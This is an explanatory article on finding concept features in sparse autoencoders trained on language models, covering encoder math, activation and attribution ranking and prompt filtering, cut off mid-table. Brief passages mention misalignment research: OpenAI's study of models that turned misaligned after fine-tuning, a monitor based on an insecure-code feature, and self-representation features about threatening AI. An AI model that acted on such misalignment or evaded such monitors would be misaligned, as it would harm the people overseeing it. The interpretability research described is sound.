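# Searching for specific features in sparse autoencoders

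## What features are and why they have to be searched for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. For example, the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on one of its models, and one feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on security holes in computer code. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research in which people try to work out what neural networks compute internally and how.

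Training produces thousands or millions of features with numbers but no names, so anyone interested in one concept has to search for the few that represent it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. These SAEs had too many features for anyone to read through, so they developed a handful of simple search methods.

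### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back to them. This running list is called the residual stream. Its values for one token at one layer are the model's activations at that point. They depend on both the token and the text before it, so the word "bridge" produces different numbers in a travel guide and in a dental brochure. The list has 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B, one of the open models for which the Qwen Team at Alibaba released SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Mathematically, the list is a vector, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

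Most individual units in language models do not stand for a single concept. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the residual stream, individual entries have little special significance.

Two hypotheses suggest a way around this problem. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the activation space rather than to an entry in the list, and the concept is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A plane has no room for a third direction nearly perpendicular to the first two, but a space with thousands of dimensions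 has room for an enormous number of such directions. Their small overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

Both remain hypotheses, and the support from SAEs is indirect. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the features in their smallest SAE with every neuron in the earlier layers of Sonnet. For 82% of those features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered the neurons. The team also inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found the features much easier to interpret. Neither result shows that the directions an SAE learns are the ones the model computes with, and the team acknowledges in the paper's abstract that rigorous methods for testing this do not yet exist.

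### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions and only a few are present at once, an activation vector should be close to a sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE learns this list, called its dictionary, from examples. The formulas below follow Templeton and colleagues, with simpler notation.

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $D$ entries, and let the SAE have $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $D$. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes one number for each feature $i$:

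$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a vector of $D$ learned weights, and its dot product with $\mathbf{x}$ is large when the two point the same way. The bias $b_i$ is a learned constant that works as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature whose total is below zero does not fire.

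The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ (again $D$ learned numbers), and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector, also learned. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small:

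$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over the training activations, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activity and pushes most features to zero on most tokens, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

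The feature vector is $\mathbf{d}_i$ scaled to length one, and the feature activation is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ multiplied by the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$. A feature is one unit of the SAE, while a concept is what a person is looking for. The loss has no term for concepts, so whether any feature matches a concept has to be tested empirically. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model supposedly represents.

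### A dictionary of three features

A case with two dimensions and three features, A, B and C, is small enough to work by hand. Each encoder vector equals its feature vector, every bias is −0.5, and $\mathbf{c}$ is zero. The input is (0.6, 0.8), which points exactly along C.

| Feature | Feature vector | Dot product with input | Activation, after bias and ReLU | Contribution to the reconstruction |
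|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.3 | (0, 0.3) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |

The contributions add up to (0.4, 0.7). This differs from the input by (0.2, 0.1), which gives a squared error of 0.05. The activations sum to 0.9, so the loss on this input is 0.05 + 0.9λ.

C fires most strongly, as it should, but A and B also fire, only because their vectors overlap with C's. Treating every active feature as a sign of its own concept would therefore produce two false positives. A feature can also fail to fire when its concept is present. The input (0.4, 0) points exactly along A, but its dot products with the three vectors are 0.4, 0 and 0.24, all below the threshold of 0.5, so no feature fires.

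The toy example also shows why training would produce C even though A and B can already reach every point in the plane. Activations of 0.6 on A and 0.8 on B would rebuild the input perfectly with a penalty of 1.4λ, while an activation of 1.0 on C alone does so with a penalty of 1.0λ. Giving a frequent combination its own feature therefore lowers the penalty.

Part of the reconstruction error comes from the bias, which lowers the activation of every active feature. Newer designs separate selecting the active features from estimating their strength. TopK SAEs keep the K largest values and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs set everything below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged. If the toy example had no biases, TopK with K = 1 or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.9 would leave only C, at 1.0, and the reconstruction would be exact. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK, with K at 50 or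 100, while McDougall and colleagues mostly use JumpReLU.

### From three features to 34 million

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose that layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the alternatives and collects the output of all earlier layers.

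| SAE | Features | Dead features | Alive features (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, which in the largest SAE is fewer than one feature in a hundred thousand. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of it may lie outside the dictionary.

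A feature counts as "dead" here if it did not fire once on a sample of 10 million tokens. The count probably includes some features that are merely rare, since one that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in such a sample. The difference hardly matters for a search, because a feature that never fires on the available text leaves the searcher no examples to identify it by.

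That leaves about 12 million features in the 34M dictionary. At one minute each, one person would need 200,000 hours to read them all, or roughly a century of full-time work.

### Labelling and searching

Labelling a feature in a dictionary means finding what it responds to. Searching means starting from a concept and finding which features, if any, stand for it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, a paper on SAEs for image-generating models, calls these the feature → concept task and the concept → feature task. Baker considers searching more important, since people who want to remove something from a model know what they want gone but don't yet know where it is.

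Labelling is now mostly automatic. A program runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and asks a language model to describe briefly what they have in common. This description is the feature's label. A typical label on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, is "words and phrases related to searching or seeking", which OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote for feature 26390 in an early layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

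Finding a concept's features takes more than labelling every feature once and then looking the concept up. Many labels are wrong, and a lookup would fall short even if they were all right.

One problem is that each label describes a single feature, but a concept may involve several. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their 1M dictionary, two in the 4M and eleven more specific ones in the 34M. A reader who saw the label of one of those eleven would not learn from it that the other ten existed. Similarly, if C is deleted from the toy dictionary, the input (0.6, 0.8) makes A and B fire together. The concept behind C is then represented only by their combination, which neither label would describe.

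The other problem is that labelling and searching depend on different properties of a feature, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. Elsewhere in machine learning, these are called precision and recall. In medical statistics, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose a sample of text has 1,000 tokens that concern insecure code, and a feature fires on 50 tokens, all of them among the 1,000. Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 5%. The label "insecure code" would fit every passage the labelling model was shown, but a monitor that relied on this feature would miss 950 of the 1,000 tokens.

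Labelling cannot reveal a feature's sensitivity, because it uses only text on which the feature fires. Estimating sensitivity requires text that contains the concept, including text on which the feature stays silent. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations per feature. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias, and they left the problem largely open. For example, one feature in their 1M dictionary fires on a broad variety of errors in computer code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero. They had good evidence for that description, but they did not claim that the feature covers all code errors, and they suspected that many other features respond to other kinds.

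So a search usually starts from examples of the concept. In the most common method that *Qwen-Scope* describes, the searcher collects one set of texts that strongly show the concept and another that does not, runs both through the SAE, and picks the features whose average activation differs most between the two. Templeton and colleagues report that labels made all their search methods much more effective, because a person can tell at a glance what each returned feature probably represents. Labels are useful for sorting through candidates, which are features that a search has returned but nobody has yet checked, but they are less useful for identifying features the search missed.

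### Dictionaries and tools in use in 2026

Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model from March 2024, and its dictionaries are outdated as a measure of scale. Most published work now uses open dictionaries for open models. The broadest set is Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer, and of up to a million at four selected layers of each model. Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement, *Gemma Scope 2*, describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab, to the company's knowledge.

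*Qwen-Scope* followed in 2026 with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for seven Qwen models. Llama Scope, an older set for Llama-3.1-8B, is still widely used. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests dictionaries from all three families. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), an audit of labels, uses Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope in order to examine what practitioners actually work with. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which have had extra training to follow users' requests.

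The single dictionaries in these sets are much smaller than Sonnet's largest, and dead features are now less of a problem. The Qwen Team added a loss term that discourages them and reports a negligible number in almost all its SAEs, though smaller dictionaries tend to have fewer dead features anyway, as Sonnet's 2% at one million features suggests. But there are many more dictionaries. Qwen3.5-27B has one for each of 64 layers, with about 82,000 features apiece, or some 5.2 million features at each of two sparsity settings. That is still too many to read, and the searcher now also has to decide which layer to look in.

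Most browsing happens on Neuronpedia, which hosts all of these families except the newest set, along with dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and other models. Its front page advertises search over 50 million features and other vectors. That figure looks out of date, since *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million for the Gemma 3 models alone. Users can search the labels by meaning, or paste in text and see which features fire when a model processes it. Those who prefer to write code can use SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs from the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

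## Reading the features active on a single prompt

In the simplest search, the searcher writes a one-sentence prompt that contains the concept, runs the model on it, and takes the activation vector at one token. They then encode this vector with the SAE, sort the active features from strongest to weakest, and read the labels of the top few. Templeton and colleagues mainly used prompts written for this purpose, sometimes just one.

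The method is quick because few features are active at once. Running the model once narrows a dictionary of 34 million features to about 300, which someone could read through in five hours. Reading the top five takes a few minutes.

### Five features on the word "Bridge"

The team's own example is the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", read at the token "Bridge". In the 34M dictionary, these features fire most strongly:

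| Rank | Feature | Fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | 17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages, such as Russian "мосту" |
| 3 | 26596740 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" |
| 4 | 21213725 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as German "Königin-Luise-Brücke" |
| 5 | 27724527 | Names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square |

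Only the top feature represents the bridge itself. Judging by their descriptions, the second would also fire on an unnamed road bridge, and the third on "Golden Gate Park". The fourth responds to the word being part of a proper name, and the fifth to the category the bridge belongs to. A single token therefore activates features for the thing, the word, the phrase and the category. Ranking them by activation strength does not separate these types, so the searcher has to read the labels to tell them apart.

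Which of the five features is the right one depends on the concept being searched for. Someone looking for "famous landmarks" would have found it in fifth place and might have missed it if they had checked only the top three. The Golden Gate Bridge is also an easy case because it is famous, has an unmistakable name and has its own feature. On other prompts, Templeton and colleagues often found features for syntax, punctuation or particular words at the top, and they used further prompts to filter these out.

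They also used the procedure for surveys, such as counting how many London boroughs had their own feature. They gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the final token, and had Sonnet write a label for each. A human rater then decided whether any label singled out the concept. The rule was strict, so "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but the same label with "especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. A failed search can therefore mean that the dictionary has no such feature, that the feature ranked below the top five, or that its label was too vague.

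### Which token to read

A token's activations reflect only the text up to and including that token, so those at "Golden" can't reflect the "Bridge" that follows. Only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt, and Templeton and colleagues usually looked at the features active on that token when they searched.

A feature may also fire most strongly on a token that doesn't contain the evidence for its concept. One California feature in Sonnet, for example, fires most strongly on the text after the word "California". The same can happen in image models, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a "Despair" feature that is most active on a patch of background floor. Tracing that activation back through the network showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

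The last token works well when the searcher has written the prompt to end on the concept, but badly on longer texts where the concept could be anywhere. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of deciding whether a text contains a concept, using directions they had trained to detect each concept in the open model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, on three text datasets.

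| Score taken from | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| The last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| The average over tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| The strongest token | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The last token did no better than a random one, and the strongest token was best on all three. This seems to be because most tokens in a passage about a concept look no different from tokens elsewhere. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored above the top 2% of unrelated tokens. Detection is easier than search because the direction is already known, and these directions were not SAE features. Goldberg and colleagues also tried SAE features. Detection remained competitive, but changing how extreme a token had to be to count made little difference, probably because training for sparsity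 already removes most weak activations.

Ranking features by their average activation over the prompt can also place a frequent feature above the feature for the concept. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, the concept's feature fires at 10 on one of them, and a frequent feature fires at 1 on all of them. Their averages are 0.5 and 1, so the frequent feature ranks higher. Ranking by maximum activation puts the concept's feature first, at 10 versus 1, but it also promotes any feature that fires strongly on a single irrelevant word.

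Anyone who does average should encode each token first, because averaging the activations first can make a feature disappear. Suppose feature A of the toy dictionary, which has the vector (1, 0) and a bias of −0.5, is read on two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 0). Encoding each token gives 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.25. Averaging the activations first gives (0.5, 0), which encodes to 0. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, an amateur experiment on the small model GPT-2 with 70 short texts, originally averaged first. Its code also included padding in the average, the blank tokens that programs add to make texts equally long. With both errors, the search found almost no features specific to one kind of text, but after both were corrected, it found one for each of the seven kinds at every layer tested. The experiment is too small to support many other conclusions, but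 averaging first can hide features in any SAE whose encoder has a threshold.

Many models receive a special start-of-sequence token before the text, and Templeton and colleagues found several features that fire strongly on it. Since no text precedes this token, its activations are the same for every prompt and carry no information about the concept. They can still dominate a ranking unless the token is left out. For example, a feature that fires at 200 on the start token and nowhere else in a ten-token prompt has an average activation of 20.

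### How strong is strong

Different features activate on different scales. Suppose feature X fires at 8 on the chosen token and has reached a maximum of 40 on other text, while feature Y fires at 4 and has a maximum of 5. X ranks first by raw activation, but Y ranks first by percentage of maximum activation, with 80% to X's 20%.

Templeton and colleagues ranked features by raw activation in their searches, though they measured steering strength in multiples of each feature's maximum. Activation as a percentage of that maximum is also worth checking, because strong activations are more specific than weak ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. A feature at 80% of its maximum is therefore better evidence that its concept is present than one at 20%. But the maximum comes from a finite sample of text. If a rare feature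 has fired only three times in the sample, its recorded maximum may be far too low, which would place it too high in a relative ranking. It therefore helps to sort by raw activation and show the percentage beside it.

Features that fire on most texts appear on almost any list of active features. In the GPT-2 experiment, the most widespread feature at each layer fired on between 87% and 98% of the texts, which ranged from Python code to casual conversation. A searcher can usually skip such features, and they are easy to recognise if the tool shows how often each feature fires on ordinary text.

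The top five of 300 active features make up less than 2% of the list, and the cutoff of five has no theoretical basis. It suits prompts that name their concept, but on other prompts the features that matter can rank much lower.

### A concept used but never stated

Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the incomplete sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Sonnet can give the correct answer, Sacramento. One way to reach it is to go from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, from the Lakers to California, and from California to its capital. The prompt doesn't contain the names of the team, the city or the state.

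The 1M dictionary has features for all three, and all are active. The Lakers feature ranks 70th by activation across the prompt, and the California feature ranks 97th. A Los Angeles feature, which fires on things like the city's telephone area codes, ranks 162nd. A searcher who read only the top five would conclude that the model was not representing California. Reading 162 labels is possible, but someone who didn't already know the steps to the answer would have little reason to pick out these three.

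The ranking fails because a feature's activation doesn't measure its effect on the answer. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) emphasises, a feature's encoder weights determine only when it fires. Its effect on the answer also depends on its decoder direction and on what later layers do with it. A feature for the word "basketball" can fire strongly on a prompt about basketball and still have no effect on which state capital the model names.

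Ablation measures a feature's effect directly by setting the feature to zero at one token, running the model again, and seeing how the output changes. This captures the full effect, but it takes one run for every active feature at every token. A prompt of 12 tokens with 300 active features at each would need 3,600 runs.

### Attribution

Attribution estimates all of these effects at once. It starts from the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The searcher picks two tokens and takes the difference between their logits:

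$$L = \text{logit}(\text{Sacramento}) - \text{logit}(\text{Albany})$$

Albany, the capital of New York, was Sonnet's most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The average logit over all tokens can also serve as the baseline.

The next step is to compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ at token $t$. The gradient is a vector with one number for each entry of $\mathbf{x}_t$, and each number gives the rate at which $L$ changes as that entry increases. One backward pass through the model, the same operation used in training, produces the gradients for all tokens. The attribution of $L$ to feature $i$ at token $t$ is then

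$$A_i(t) = \left(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} L \cdot \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert}\right) \times f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

The bracket is the dot product of the gradient with the feature vector, and the other factor is the feature activation. Ablation turns the feature off by removing $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the activation vector. If $L$ were linear in that vector, this would lower $L$ by exactly $A_i(t)$. A feature with positive attribution pushes the model towards Sacramento, and one with negative attribution pushes it towards Albany.

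The toy dictionary shows how much the two rankings can differ. The input is again (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the output is $L = 4x_1 - 3x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the entries of the activation vector. The gradient is then (4, −3).

| Feature | Feature vector | Activation | Gradient · feature vector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.3 | −3 | −0.9 |
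| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

C is the most active feature, but it moves the activations in a direction that doesn't affect the output. A is the least active and the only one that raises $L$. The attributions equal the ablation effects in this example because $L$ is linear, but in a real model they are approximations.

Templeton and colleagues checked the approximation for Sonnet by ablating every active feature on two prompts, and it was good on both. One was the Kobe Bryant prompt, and the other has John say he wants to be alone and ends with "John feels". The correlations in this table cover both prompts, but the overlap covers only the Kobe Bryant prompt.

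| | Ranking by activation | Ranking by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ablation effect | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Features in its top ten that are also in the top ten by ablation | 3 | 8 |

The five features with the largest ablation effects on the Kobe Bryant prompt represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Ranking features by attribution gives the same top five in a slightly different order.

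The "John feels" prompt shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. For predicting "sad" over "happy", attribution and ablation both rank the same two features highest. One fires on expressions of a need to be alone, and Templeton and colleagues report that it is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on sadness and is active on "John feels", although the earlier text doesn't mention sadness. Ranking by average activation, excluding the start token, also puts the need to be alone first, but a feature for the "be" in "want to be" and one for the word "alone" come second and third. All three methods therefore find the need to be alone, which the text states, but the top three features by activation don't include the inferred sadness.

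Attribution also lets a searcher start from a behaviour, such as a refusal, and look for the features that contribute to it without guessing their subject beforehand. When a user asks Sonnet how to synthesise methamphetamine and the reply has begun with "I", the feature with the highest attribution for "cannot" as the next word is a general harm feature. It fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

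### What attribution leaves out

A feature's attribution can be high on one prompt and low on another, even when both are about the same subject. In another prompt, Sonnet had to complete a sentence about the biggest rival of the team Kobe Bryant played for, where the expected answer was "Boston", for the Boston Celtics. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected, since the state is irrelevant to the question. This is good evidence that the method tracks what the model uses and not just the general subject. It also means that whether someone finds the California feature this way depends on which question about Kobe Bryant they use.

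The searcher also has to choose two possible next tokens such that the concept affects which one the model favors. This is easy for a state capital but may take several attempts for a concept such as insecure code or flattery. The choice also affects which features the search finds. Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked. With other baseline tokens, attribution and ablation found features broadly related to trivia questions or geography. The researchers suspect that these features lead the model to continue with a city name rather than something true but useless, such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball".

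On some other prompts, the top features concerned only the wording of the input or the next output word, with no intermediate steps. The team attributes this to the relevant computation happening before or after the middle layer, the only layer their dictionaries covered. The newer open dictionaries cover every layer, so the main obstacle to checking the others is now the effort involved. However, the correlation of 0.81 comes from two prompts on one model.

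### Later tests of attribution

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports a broader test, comparing attribution with methods that rank features by how their activations vary with the output across many prompts. The test used four open models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama-3.1-8B) and eleven tasks, such as country languages, antonyms and simple addition.

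They illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. One of the statistical methods had selected 39 features for the task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero at every token except the start token hardly changes the probability. Doing the same with the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient predicted both results closely. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

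In aggregate, where ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe (a linear classifier or regression fitted to activations) was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for any feature that never fires there. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% to 37% of the selected features had a real attribution but a predicted effect of zero or close to it, and almost all of these never fired on the last token. Reading features only at the end of a prompt can therefore miss those that act at an earlier token and whose effects later layers carry forward.

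More text would not solve the underlying problem. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, data on how activations and outputs vary together do not determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, two activations are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly across any number of prompts, yet changing it alone does not affect the output. The gradient distinguishes the two immediately. Features with related meanings often fire together, so this situation is likely to come up in a search.

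Attribution was a better guide to choosing features, but far from perfect. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues tested whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest effect when added at its maximum observed activation. This was true for attribution in 16 combinations, the statistical method in three and the probe in one. Attribution's estimate of the effect is almost exact for small changes but gets worse as they grow. At a feature's maximum activation, the estimate still has the right sign for nearly all features, but at five times the maximum it is off by more than half in most cases. Templeton and colleagues steered the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, well outside the range where a linear estimate is reliable.

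Activation and attribution therefore suit different aims. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature one score for how well its activations match the words associated with it, and another for how well its effect on generated text matches those words. Features with high effect scores were much better for steering, while those with high activation scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Activation is thus a good starting point for detecting a concept in text, but anyone who wants to change the model's output should rank features by effect.

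OpenAI's interpretability team also uses attribution. Its earlier work on models that became misaligned after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) began by selecting the features whose activations changed most after fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead uses attribution to study the misaligned outputs themselves.

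Attribution multiplies by activation, so it depends on how a dictionary distributes activity across its features. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares how often features fire with whether attribution marks them as causally important, across 20 SAEs. In three of the four designs, rarer features were more likely to be marked important, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In TopK SAEs, frequent features were more likely to be marked important, with a correlation of +0.74. The paper's explanation is that the TopK rule ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires, and attribution is sensitive to strength. Skipping frequent features is therefore riskier in a TopK set such as *Qwen-Scope*, at least when ranking by attribution.

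Some researchers also estimate the effect of one feature on another in a later layer, to map how a model gets from input to answer. The linear estimate is less reliable for these effects because it assumes that the same later features stay active after the change. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests that assumption by setting single features to zero. On five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, this changed which later features were active in 74% to 89% of cases, and the features that switched on or off made up most of the total change. On a pair of ReLU dictionaries, some feature switched on or off in 69% of cases, but such features contributed only about 5% of the change, because a ReLU activation grows gradually from zero instead of jumping. Ranking features by their effect on a logit avoids this problem, since the gradient passes through the model's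 own layers and not through a second SAE.

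## Filtering with positive and negative prompts

The strongest features on a single prompt often reflect its grammar or punctuation rather than the concept being searched for. Comparing several prompts removes many of these features. Templeton and colleagues kept only the features that were active on every prompt in a set about the concept, and often discarded any that were also active on a "negative" prompt, one without the concept. They found this very useful for identifying a concept's features quickly, and a handful of prompts was usually enough.

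### How the filter works

Let $P$ be the set of positive prompts, which contain the concept, and $N$ the set of negative prompts, which don't. Let $f_i(p)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on prompt $p$. The filter returns these candidates:

$$S = \{\, i : f_i(p) > 0 \text{ for every } p \in P \text{ and } f_i(n) = 0 \text{ for every } n \in N \,\}$$

As with a single prompt, the searcher can read the activation at the last token or take each feature's maximum over the whole prompt.

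Suppose someone is looking for features about earthquakes and writes three positives and one negative:

- Positive 1: "The earthquake destroyed the church."
- Positive 2: "Seismologists recorded a tremor near Lima."
- Positive 3: "The quake left the hospital without power."
- Negative: "The flood destroyed the church."

The table shows where five invented features would fire if the searcher read whole prompts.

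| Feature | Positive 1 | Positive 2 | Positive 3 | Negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| The word "earthquake" | Yes | No | No | No | Removed |
| Churches | Yes | No | No | Yes | Removed |
| Full stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Natural disasters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |

The positive prompts remove features tied to the wording or subject of one prompt, such as a feature for the word "earthquake". The negative prompt removes features that all the prompts activate for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as a feature for full stops. It also removes the feature for natural disasters, because the negative prompt is about a flood. The searcher then sorts the remaining candidates by activation and reads their labels.

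### Published examples

Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and many of its features fire on both, although the team trained the dictionaries on text alone. Negative prompts were especially important for image searches because some features fired strongly on many images regardless of what they showed. In one search, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed every feature also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining feature was the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The next two fire on descriptions of places in San Francisco and on the city's phone numbers, and the fourth fires on descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

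The features for the word "bridge", which ranked second and fourth on the text prompt, are not among these four. That makes sense because the picture shows a bridge but doesn't contain the word. One negative prompt was enough here because the two pictures have little in common beyond being pictures.

Another search looked for features connected with how Sonnet represents itself. The four positives were questions that a user might put to the model:

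- "What is it like to be you?"
- "What's going on in your head?"
- "How are you doing?"
- "How do you feel?"

The negative prompt was "What is the weather today?", in the same chat format. Templeton and colleagues list the twelve features that were most active across the four questions and inactive on the weather question. Four concern machines: robots referred to as "he" or "she", androids and cyborgs, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and statements that machines lack consciousness or emotions. Others fire on ghosts and souls, on being trapped, on fictional characters who realise they are fictional, and on employees doing service work. The strongest feature fires when someone answers "I'm fine" without meaning it. The remaining three fire on first-person words, reported speech and negation.

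The team thinks the model's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They caution that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals, and that active features for consciousness don't imply that it is conscious. Sonnet might use a feature for emotions when telling a user that it has no emotions, or one for harmful AI when explaining that Anthropic trained it to be harmless. The filter can't determine how the model is using these features, and the team left that question open.

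For some searches, the team had Claude 3 models write the prompts, for instance by requesting examples of "AIs pretending to be good". This is an easy way to vary the wording. Someone who writes ten prompts on one theme is likely to reuse the same words and sentence patterns, and features for those would pass the filter.

### How many features pass by chance

Some features will pass a filter by luck. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the concept and fires on a share $q$ of all prompts, independently from one prompt to the next. It fires on all of $a$ positives with probability $q^a$ and stays silent on all of $b$ negatives with probability $(1-q)^b$, so it passes with probability

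$$q^a(1-q)^b$$

Multiplying this by the number of such features gives the expected number of false survivors. The table shows the result for 1,000 frequent features and 100,000 rarer ones.

| Positives | Negatives | Survivors of 1,000 features at q = 0.5 | Survivors of 100,000 features at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 63 | 970 |
| 3 | 0 | 125 | 0.1 |
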